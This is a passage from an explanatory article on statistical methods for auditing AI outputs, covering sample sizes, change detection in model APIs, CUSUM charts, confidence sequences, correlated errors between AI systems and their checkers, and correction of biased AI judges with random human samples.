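Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and releases changes to small "canary" groups first. These checks did not reveal the faults in time. The company says that its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users began to complain in early August, but the company could not tell the complaints from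 normal variation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change.

### How many checks it takes to see a small fault

Anthropic did not publish error rates, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose that 2% of normal answers are wrong and that half of the misrouted ones are. If a share m of requests goes to the wrong servers, the overall error rate is

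p₁ = 0.02 × (1 − m) + 0.5 × m.

At m = 0.8% this is 2.38%, and at m = 16% it is 9.68%. An auditor who knows the normal rate, p₀ = 2%, wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time and detects the higher rate 80% of the time. The usual approximation for the number of random checks is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

| Share of requests misrouted | Overall error rate | Random checks needed |
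|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (the ceiling for Vertex AI) | 2.0002% | about 33 billion |
| 0.18% (the peak on Bedrock) | 2.09% | about 165,000 |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's own service at first) | 2.38% | about 8,700 |
| 16% (the worst hour) | 9.68% | about 40 |

An auditor who checks 8,700 answers expects to find 174 errors in normal operation and 207 with the fault, and raises the alarm at 196. To finish these checks before the fault grew on 29 August, the auditor would have had to check about 360 answers a day from 5 August. If only a quarter of the misrouted answers were wrong, the auditor would need about 37,000 checks.

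By the same arithmetic, a small first release could miss such a fault. Of 1,000 requests in a canary group, about eight would go to the wrong servers and add about four errors to the usual 20. Chance alone often moves the count by that much.

### A worse product around the same model

In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026), Anthropic traced the problems to three changes to the product. It found that its API (the interface through which other software calls the model) and its serving system were unaffected.

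| Change | In force | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model forgot why it had made its choices |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | One evaluation fell by 3% |

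Anthropic deliberately gave up some quality for speed when it lowered the effort setting, and later called this the wrong tradeoff. The instruction to be brief shipped on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, but the 3% drop also appeared when the company tested the older Opus 4.6 with that instruction.

From 11 to 15 April none of the three changes was in force. An audit of those five days would have found the tool working normally, and its result would have been out of date the next day.

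Tests missed the faults for different reasons. The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle, and human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test did not catch it. An unrelated change to the display of the model's reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Many of the company's staff used a different version of the tool from its customers. Anthropic tested the instruction to be brief internally for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it chose. It found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set.

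A drop of that size is hard to detect in any case. If the share of tasks a tool solves falls from 80% to 77%, the formula above gives a required sample of about 1,100 tasks for the same 5% test and 80% chance of detection.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from doing research before editing code to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms fit the three causes. Her method needed records from before and after the changes, which an organisation can keep for its own systems.

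### Changes that nobody announces

Anthropic explained its faults publicly after finding them, but customers of other providers may never hear of a change. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave for the first word of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next day's and flagged only jumps far outside the endpoint's usual range.

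The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random, an organisation that uses one such endpoint and audits monthly has about a 7% chance of a change between two audits. The researchers had no independent record of what had happened. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

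Most endpoints don't reveal probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for prompts on which a model's two most likely first words are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so an endpoint that used to alternate between two words begins to give only one. Over 23 days, eight of 53 endpoints changed in this way. One of these changes matches a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

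Running such a test hourly with the probability method costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. These tests show that something changed but not whether the answers got worse, so an auditor can use them to decide when to start a new audit. They would not have helped with Claude Code, where the API stayed the same. They would also have been unreliable for detecting the routing fault in its early weeks, when 0.8% of requests were misrouted, because 24 requests had only an 18% chance of including a misrouted one.

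### Restarting the count at each version

The simplest remedy is to keep a separate count of checks for each version of the system. The organisation stores the model version, the instructions, the settings and the platform with every output. When any of them changes, the count starts again from zero.

Suppose 1,000 checks of the old version and 50 of the new one all come back clean. Pooling them gives an upper bound of 0.29% on the error rate by the rule of three. The new version alone has a bound of about 6%, and only this bound applies to the outputs that users now receive. An organisation that changes its instructions every two weeks and checks 100 outputs a week never has more than 200 checks of one version, so it can never claim an error rate below 1.5%. To claim a lower rate, it can change the system less often, check more outputs, or argue that a particular change was too small to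 affect the errors. It should be slow to rely on that last argument, because the deletion of old reasoning in Claude Code was meant as a small efficiency gain.

Restarting the count assumes that the auditor knows when the system changed, and a customer of an outside provider may not.

### Sampling by version and platform

An auditor who knows which server produced each answer can sample from each type of server separately. In the routing example, half the answers in a sample of short requests from the long-input servers would be wrong. An auditor who checks five of them and raises the alarm at two or more errors detects the fault 81% of the time and raises a false alarm 0.4% of the time. Sampling from all requests would take about 8,700 checks for the same chance of detection. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor weights each group by its share of the traffic, as in any stratified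 sample.

This works only if the records contain the feature that matters. Anthropic's engineers could have known the server type, but a customer could at most have compared one platform with another. An auditor also cannot sample separately by every recorded feature, because the groups soon become too small.

A gradual release lets the auditor sample two versions at the same time. If the organisation randomly assigns requests to the old and new versions, both receive the same mix of inputs, so a difference in error rates comes from the version. Distinguishing a 2% rate from a 10% rate takes about 110 checks of each version, with the same 5% test and 80% chance of detection. The comparison assumes that the checker is equally accurate on both versions, which is not always true.

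The trial also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. A half-hour trial would include no Claude Code session that had been idle for an hour. Anthropic now plans "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wide release.

### Cumulative-sum charts

Between known changes, an auditor can watch for a rise in the error rate with a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The auditor chooses a normal error rate p₀ and a higher rate p₁ that would warrant an alarm. For each checked output, the auditor adds to a running score the logarithm of the result's probability under p₁ divided by its probability under p₀. A wrong output adds ln(p₁/p₀), and a correct one adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative.

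For p₀ = 2% and p₁ = 10%, these are 1.61 and −0.085. In round numbers, with 0.085 as the unit, the procedure is:

1. Start the score at 0.
2. After a wrong output, add 19. After a correct one, subtract 1, but never go below 0.
3. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen level, and start again after investigating.

Because the score cannot fall below zero, a long run of correct outputs does not hide a later fault. If the alarm level is 41, three errors trigger the alarm even with up to 16 correct outputs between them.

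The level sets the trade between false alarms and delay. The table gives average numbers of checks, starting from a score of 0.

| Alarm level | Checks until a false alarm, error rate 2% | Checks until an alarm, error rate 10% | Checks until an alarm, error rate 2.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | about 1,060 | 38 | about 670 |
| 60 | about 5,200 | 56 | about 2,700 |
| 79 | about 26,000 | 75 | about 10,000 |

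Each step up the table's alarm levels makes false alarms about five times rarer and delays detection by only about 19 checks when the error rate has risen to 10%. The chart is therefore very good at finding a fault like the one in Anthropic's worst hour, but it is nearly useless for the 0.8% fault. At an alarm level of 41, the chart raises an alarm after 670 checks on average when the 0.8% fault is present and after 1,060 when it is not, so an alarm is only weak evidence of a fault.

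An auditor can set p₁ closer to 2%, but small rises remain expensive. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, gives the general rule. If false alarms are to come at least A checks apart on average, the shortest possible delay is roughly

ln A / [p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))].

The quantity in brackets measures how much information one check provides about the difference between the two rates. It is 0.084 for a rise to 10% and 0.00035 for a rise to 2.38%, so detecting the smaller rise takes about 240 times as many checks. Cao also proves that if an auditor checks only a fraction b of outputs and picks them without looking at the inputs, up to about 1/b further outputs can go by in the worst case before the next check. At 1% sampling, that is 100 outputs.

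The average time to a false alarm can also be misleading. Cao describes a procedure that raises an alarm immediately 99% of the time and otherwise waits so long that its average is excellent, though nobody could use it. An auditor should also calculate the chance of a false alarm within, say, the first month.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that the cumulative-sum rule achieves the shortest possible delay, but this assumes the auditor knows both error rates. The table's figures also assume that errors are independent while the rate is steady. Suppose errors occur at the normal 2% rate but come in runs of three, and the auditor checks consecutive outputs. A run then begins about once in 150 checks, and each one triggers the alarm at level 41, so false alarms are about seven times as frequent as in the table. If the auditor checks a random 1% of outputs instead, the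 sample will rarely include more than one error from the same run.

### Confidence sequences

Many auditors prefer to report an error rate with a margin of error and update it as checks come in. An ordinary 95% interval is unsuitable for this because it is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains. If an auditor calculates a new interval at each of ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one excludes the true rate is about 19%, and calculating more intervals increases it further.

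A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate, however long the series continues. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) gives general methods for constructing such sequences. For a constant error rate, one version is short enough to derive here.

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on the result of each check, at odds that would be fair if the true error rate were p. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, whatever the betting strategy. If the gambler does reach $20, the auditor can reject p. Now let the gambler spread the first dollar evenly over all possible error rates and bet as if each were true. After n checks with x errors, the gambler's money is

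1 / [(n + 1) × C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x)],

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x outputs from n. The interval after n checks therefore contains every p for which

(n + 1) × C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n−x) > 0.05.

With a confidence sequence, the auditor can recalculate the interval after every check and stop at any time, but the interval is wider. After 300 checks with no errors, the upper bound is 2.9%, compared with 1% under the rule of three. If the normal error rate is 2%, an auditor who planned to look once, after 100 checks, could raise the alarm at six errors. With the confidence sequence, it would take at least nine errors in those 100 checks for the interval to exclude 2%.

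A cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm, and its alarm level determines how long that takes on average. With a confidence sequence, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 5%, but this stricter limit makes it slower to detect a real change. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) used simulated data to compare cumulative-sum and similar charts with a monitor whose false-alarm guarantee holds at all times. The charts had the advantage of using the true new error rate. They took a median of 24 to 442 checks to detect a change, depending on its size, while the monitor took 139 to 1,101.

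The formula above assumes one constant rate, so it can't describe a system that has changed. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a sequence for the average of all the error rates so far, which may change over time. The alarm sounds when

lower bound on the average error rate so far > upper bound on the normal error rate + tolerance.

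The upper bound comes from an audit before deployment, so the auditor doesn't need to know the normal error rate exactly. The method still assumes that the outputs checked are independent draws, though their error rate can vary in any way. The allowance for uncertainty can be large. A simple bound based on Hoeffding's inequality adds 3.9 percentage points to the rate found in 1,000 earlier checks, though the researchers use a tighter one.

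Researchers tested an error-rate monitor on a small language model that answered questions, giving the monitor one correctly marked answer at each step. From step 200 they fed the model questions chosen because a related model had failed them. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 530. When another language model also marked 15 more answers per step, and the researchers used the correct marks to remove its bias, the alarm came at about step 500. They had allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have lengthened the delay.

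An average over all checks since the beginning reacts slowly to a change after a long good record. Suppose a system's error rate has been 2% for 10,000 checks, then rises to 10%, and the tolerance is one point. The true average doesn't pass 3% until about 1,430 checks after the rise, and the alarm comes later still. The chart with its level at 41 would raise the alarm after about 38 checks. Restarting the sequence at each known version change reduces the problem.

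### When the inputs change but the system does not

An error rate can rise because users ask different questions. In the earlier refund example, refund questions made up 10% of the customer-service model's traffic. The model got 20% of refund answers and 0.5% of the others wrong, or 2.45% overall. If the refund share rises to 30% after the holidays, the overall rate becomes 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 0.5% = 6.35%. Reversing a recent software update would not lower it, because the model's error rate on each type of question has not changed.

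An auditor can predict this change without new checks by reweighting, which means multiplying the last audit's error rate for each type of input by that type's share of current traffic and adding the results. If a new audit finds an error rate of about 6%, the change in questions explains the rise. If it finds 10%, something else has probably changed as well, and the auditor should look at the system.

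The method assumes that the error rate within each type of input has stayed the same. It fails if refund questions have become harder, for example because a new product has complicated terms. It also can't estimate the error rate for a type of input that the earlier audit did not include. When a type that was rare in the earlier audit becomes more common, the uncertainty in its error rate has a larger effect on the overall rate. If the earlier audit included only 40 refund questions, their error rate has a standard error of 6.3 points. This contributed 0.6 points to the uncertainty of the overall rate when refunds were 10% of traffic, and it contributes 1.9 points when they are 30%.

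The size of a shift in the inputs is a poor guide to whether errors have increased. Cao applied a model built on Californian survey data about income to other parts of the United States. The inputs from Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate was 14.9% in DC and 27.8% in South Dakota, compared with 17.1% in California. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore shifts that do little harm, so its alarm has to depend on outputs that have been checked for errors.

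An auditor can still use the inputs to decide when to check more. Cao tested a rule that starts intensive checking when the inputs look unusual and raises an alarm based only on the results of those checks. When a harmful change also altered the inputs, this rule detected it faster than rules that ignored them. But after a harmless shift, it required checking nearly every output, because the inputs continued to look unusual. An organisation that uses such a rule needs a limit on how long the extra checking lasts.

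An auditor can store past inputs and rerun them after each change to test the system separately from its inputs. If the error rate rises on the same inputs, the system is the likely cause. Anthropic's evaluations were tests of this general kind, but they missed faults that depended on the server or on an idle session, so the stored set should include the conditions of real use as well as the questions.

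The right answers can also change. If a company shortens its refund period on 1 March, a model that still quotes the old period is wrong from that day, even if the model, its instructions and the customers' questions haven't changed. Neither reweighting February's error rates nor rerunning stored questions against the old answer key would reveal these errors.

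## What if the checker makes the same mistakes as the AI?

If a checker passes some wrong outputs, a sampling audit estimates only the rate of errors that the checker notices. Checking more outputs makes that estimate more precise but brings it no closer to the true error rate. The gap is widest when the checker overlooks the same errors that the AI makes, which may happen when the checker is another language model or a person who has just read the AI's answer.

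### The rate that an imperfect checker reports

Two numbers describe a checker. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of wrong outputs that it rejects. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of correct outputs that it passes. If a fraction p of all outputs is wrong, the checker rightly rejects p × Se of them and wrongly rejects (1 − p) × (1 − Sp), so the measured error rate is

m = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp).

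Suppose 5% of a customer-service model's answers are wrong and a second model checks them. The second model never rejects a correct answer, but flags only one in five wrong answers. The audit then reports an error rate of 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%.

| Answers checked | Rejections expected | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 0.0% to 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% |

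The true rate of 5% lies outside every interval, and even if the second model read every answer, the audit would report exactly 1%. The same problem arises when a sample shows no errors. The rule of three bounds only the rate of errors the checker would notice, so the bound on the true error rate is 3/(n × Se), where Se is the share of errors the checker catches. With this checker, 300 checks that find no errors support a claim that the true rate is below 5%, not below 1%.

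The measured rate can also be too high. If a checker catches every error but rejects 4% of correct answers, a true rate of 1% is measured as about 5%. The two kinds of mistake can cancel out. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, a true rate of 5% gives a measured rate of 4.95%, although the checker misses a fifth of the errors and about a fifth of its rejections are wrong. If the true rate then falls to 1%, the same checker gives a measured rate of 1.8%.

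### When the author and the checker fail together

A checker that does well on a general test may still catch only a small share of one system's errors. Suppose each input contains a trap, such as an exception buried in a contract. The AI writing the answer falls into the trap with probability p₁, and the checker would overlook it with probability p₂. If the AI avoids the trap, its answer is correct whether or not the checker notices the trap, so an error escapes only when both fail.

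If their failures are independent, both fail with probability p₁ × p₂. If the failures have a correlation of ρ, the covariance adds a second term:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses this relation to argue that auditors should grade how independent a checker is instead of just declaring it independent. The table shows the effect when the AI and the checker each fail on 5% of inputs.

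| ρ | Both fail | Share of the author's errors caught | Error rate the audit reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% | 4.75% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 76% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 47.5% | 2.4% |
| 0.79 | 4.0% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The checker overlooks 5% of traps in every row, so it would get the same excellent score each time on a random mix of inputs. The studies of test questions described earlier scored each answer as right or wrong and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 between different models' errors. At those correlations, this checker would catch between 33% and 59% of the author's errors. The comparison is rough because two models that both get a question wrong may give different answers, and the checker would then reject the author's answer.

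Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s with programs written by people. Some proposed running several versions of a safety-critical program and accepting the majority result. Others proposed testing two versions against each other and treating agreement as proof that both were right. Both ideas assume that programs written separately fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The researchers ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

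Six of the versions never failed, and all but four succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight versions failed at once. Four programmers, for example, made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is not equivalent at a computer's limited precision. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it. The original paper had claimed only that independence failed for this one program, and that running several versions might still help, though less than theory predicted.

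People who work separately can still make correlated errors, because some inputs are harder than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander credit this theory to Eckhardt and Lee and, later, Littlewood and Miller. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each person fails on a random half of those and on none of the rest. Each person then fails on 0.5% of inputs. Two people both fail on 0.25%, 100 times what independence predicts, and ρ is about 0.5. So a human checker who shares no software or training data with the AI can still miss its errors.

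### Panels of AI judges

Organisations sometimes take a majority vote among several AI judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much such a panel adds, using nine judges from seven model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

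The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the design-effect formula, the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of those pairs, they all chose the same wrong label. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs in total, so 9.1% of its unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli puts the figure for independent judges at about 0.02%.

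The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of statements, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Giving more weight to accurate judges hardly helped, and telling the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem either. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, and a panel with the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 votes.

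Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous statements. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. Kohli's tasks all asked judges to choose between fixed labels, so the correlation may differ when judges assess long answers or code.

Ghanem and Al-Bander used Kohli's result to estimate how many errors a panel could never catch. In their model, a shared cause makes the author model and all the judges fail together with probability γ, and otherwise each fails independently. If each model fails on 10% of inputs and nine judges are worth only two independent votes, γ is about 4.6%. One judge then lets errors through on 4.9% of inputs, compared with 1% if there were no shared cause. Nine judges still let errors through on 4.6% of inputs, even if one objection is enough to reject an answer. Ghanem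 and Al-Bander describe 4.6% as the highest value consistent with the panel's correlation, so the true rate of uncatchable errors could be lower.

Panels of checkers seem to work better when the auditor collects every objection instead of counting votes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

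Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also accumulate when objections are pooled. If nine judges each wrongly objected to 5% of correct outputs, independently of one another, 37% of correct outputs would draw at least one objection, and someone would have to look at all of those. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, mentions the same risk.

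### An auditor that repeated what it read

An AI checker may also fail because it reads the wrong material. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, simulated a six-step supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. At each step an AI agent, acting for a separate company, examined the paperwork and filed a report. In some runs, but not all, Arslan introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier records. The agents were GPT-4.1 mini in one set of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another. A different model, Qwen3-30B, then acted as auditor and tried to name the step where the fault was introduced.

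| | GPT-4.1 mini agents | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| No fault, but an agent raised a false alarm: auditor blamed an innocent company | 34.4% | 62.6% |
| Fault, and an agent named the true step: auditor found it from the reports | 70.5% | 80.6% |
| Fault, and no agent named the true step: auditor found it from the reports | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| Fault, and no agent named the true step: auditor found it from the original documents | 60.3% | 69.4% |

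A random guess among the five steps would be right 20% of the time, so when the agents were wrong, the auditor did worse with their reports than it would have by guessing. The same auditor did well with the original documents, so its ability was not the main obstacle. It also correctly made no accusation in any of the 7,996 fault-free runs in which every agent had stayed silent. Together with the false alarms, this suggests that the auditor mostly repeated what the agents had claimed.

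Arslan then deleted the clause that named the suspected step from each report and left the agents' observations in place. Where the agents had been wrong, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2% with the GPT agents and from 8.7% to 35.4% with the Claude agents. Where they had been right, it fell from 70.5% to 55.7% with the GPT agents and from 80.6% to 71.6% with the Claude agents. At these rates, deleting the clause raises overall accuracy if the agents' suggestions are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. The Claude agents were wrong about that often, so the deletion barely changed the auditor's overall accuracy with them.

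Stronger auditors had the same problem. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, deleting the clause raised accuracy by 8.5 to 39 points when the agents were wrong. In a second simulation, of a software delivery process, the gains were larger and the losses were too small to distinguish from zero. Both settings were artificial. Arslan had preregistered the study to test a different hypothesis, about shared responsibility, which the data did not support. The deletion experiment was a follow-up, but Arslan fixed the plans for the stronger auditors and the second simulation before collecting their data.

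In a sampling audit, an output may come with material suggesting that it is correct, such as the model's own explanation, a confidence score or a note that an earlier check passed. A checker that reads this material may repeat its claims.

### Reviewers who see the AI's answer first

People are also influenced by an answer they have already seen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes a pre-registered experiment in which 410 paid annotators labelled the themes in quotations from community meetings. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama and could ignore them.

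The annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions moved strongly towards them. When the researchers used these labels as the answer key for the model, it scored significantly higher than it did against labels from people who had worked unaided. The task was subjective, so a changed label was not necessarily a mistake. But for an audit, it matters that the model scored higher only because its reviewers had seen its answers. The annotators were more confident with suggestions but no faster. They averaged 54 seconds per item without help and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions, though part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

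In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first without a language model and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the model's advice was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time if it had no supporting citation and only 35% of the time if it had one. If an audit's reviewers rejected only 35% of wrong answers, the audit would report a true error rate of 5% as 1.75%.

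*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy below the level they reached unaided.

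A randomised trial of an AI system for lung pathology seems to point the other way. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that among 5,264 readings with AI help, 9.1% changed from a wrong diagnosis to a right one and only 0.6% lost accuracy. But the 0.6% is a share of all readings, most of which involved no AI error that could mislead anyone. AI help can improve the average diagnosis and still make doctors poor judges of the AI. The average matters most for treating patients, but an audit depends on what reviewers do in the few cases where the AI is wrong.

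In a blind review, the reviewer works out the answer from the original material before seeing the AI's, then compares the two. This takes more effort when the AI's answer is long, and the reviewer still has to decide whether a difference is an error. Some of the benefit probably comes from making the reviewer open the source. In *Counting the Bandages*, 20 of 36 reviews corrected a wrong figure. Those were the only reviews in which the reviewer had looked up a line in the source that exposed the mistake.

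### Correcting the checker with a random human sample

An organisation can keep a cheap, biased AI checker if people also check a random sample of the same outputs. The method is called prediction-powered inference. Score each verdict 1 for "wrong" and 0 for "correct". The AI checker reads all N outputs in the lot and people read n of them, chosen at random. The estimate is then

estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum over all outputs of the AI's verdict + (1/n) × sum over the human sample of (human verdict − AI's verdict).

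The first term is the rate the AI checker reports, and the second is the average amount by which that rate is too low or too high. Because the human sample is random, the second term is right on average no matter what mistakes the AI checker makes or how closely they match the author's.

In the opening example, suppose the lot has 100,000 answers, of which 5,000 are wrong. The AI checker rejects 1,000 of the wrong answers, so the first term is 1%. People then check 1,000 random answers. On average they find 50 errors, 10 of which the AI checker also caught. The second term is 40/1,000 = 4%, and the estimate is 5%.

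Whether the AI checker saves any human work depends on how often it is right. The table assumes a true error rate of 5% and 1,000 human checks.

| AI checker | Rate it reports alone | Standard error after correction | Human checks needed for the same precision without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 90%, specificity 99.5% | 4.98% | 0.31 points | about 4,900 |
| Sensitivity 20%, specificity 100% | 1% | 0.62 points | about 1,240 |
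| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 90% | 12% | 1.07 points | about 410 |

Using the last checker is worse than using none, since 1,000 human checks alone would have a standard error of 0.69 points. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) uses a more general version that avoids most of this loss. This version replaces the AI's verdict with an estimate of the probability that the output is wrong, given that verdict and other known features such as length. In the last row, an answer has about a 21% chance of being wrong if the checker rejects it and about a 3% chance if the checker passes it. Using these values instead of 1 and 0 reduces the standard error to 0.66 points. The auditor has to calculate each output's probability without using the human verdict on that output, or the audit's estimate becomes biased. The version also lets people check some kinds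 of output more often than others, with results weighted to account for each output's chance of selection, as in any targeted sample.

Rare misses remain hard to measure. If people check 300 random outputs and agree with the AI checker on all of them, the correction and its calculated standard error are both zero. By the rule of three, the checker could still be missing errors in up to 1% of all outputs. If it reports an error rate of 0.1%, the audit therefore supports only the claim that the true rate is below about 1.1%.

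The correction also relies on the human verdicts being correct. If the reviewers see the AI's answer and the AI checker's approval before they decide, they will tend to agree with both, and the second term will shrink towards zero. Blind review therefore matters most for the human sample.

### Why a checker's error rates do not carry over

It would be cheaper to measure a checker's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them. Solving the formula for the measured rate gives

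p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1),

a correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978. In the opening example it gives 0.01 / 0.2 = 5%, which is right. But sensitivity depends on which errors the system makes, and another system may make errors that are harder to spot.

Ameur and colleagues proved how large the resulting mistake is. If Se and Sp are the values from the original measurement, and Se* and Sp* are the checker's true values on the new system, the corrected estimate is off by

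[p × (Se* − Se) + (1 − p) × (Sp − Sp*)] / (Se + Sp − 1),

however many outputs the checker reads. Suppose a checker had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99% on an old model. A new model makes subtler mistakes, and the checker notices only 30% of them. If 5% of the new model's answers are wrong, the checker reports 2.45%, and the correction turns this into 1.8%. If the old model's true rate was 4%, the correction still gives 4% for it. The new model then appears to make fewer than half as many errors as the old one, although it makes more.

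Ameur and colleagues cite data from AgentRewardBench, in which experts and AI judges both marked agents' work on website tasks. Three of the AI judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. An agent that works in many small steps would therefore look worse than one that finishes quickly, even if both succeeded equally often. Ameur and colleagues took these figures from an earlier analysis without rerunning it, and the figures don't show that length itself caused the drop.

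Their own evidence consists of theorems and simulations. With four simulated agents, a correction based on a single pair of error rates was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Corrections based on a random sample checked by humans were off by less than 0.3 points on average. Nobody has yet run the full procedure on real agents with live AI judges.

Adding more AI judgements does not reliably fix the correction. If a judge recognises a certain kind of success 30% of the time, a majority vote over repeated attempts recognises it even less often, so voting can increase the bias. Measuring the judge separately on each kind of run can work, but it takes many human labels. In a simulation with 48 kinds of run, 600 labels gave enough data for kinds of run that made up only 21% of the new agent's runs, and the estimates were off by 18.8 points on average.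 With 4,800 labels, they were still off by 7.7 points. Having people check a random 12% of the new agent's runs reduced the error to about two points.

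## What should an auditor do when errors share a cause?

Financial auditors already have rules for errors that share a cause, because one wrong software setting can affect thousands of entries in a company's books. They must look for the cause of an error, trace it through the records and treat a changed process as a new one. These duties carry over well to AI outputs, but the rule that lets an auditor test an automated procedure only once does not.

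### Following an error to its cause

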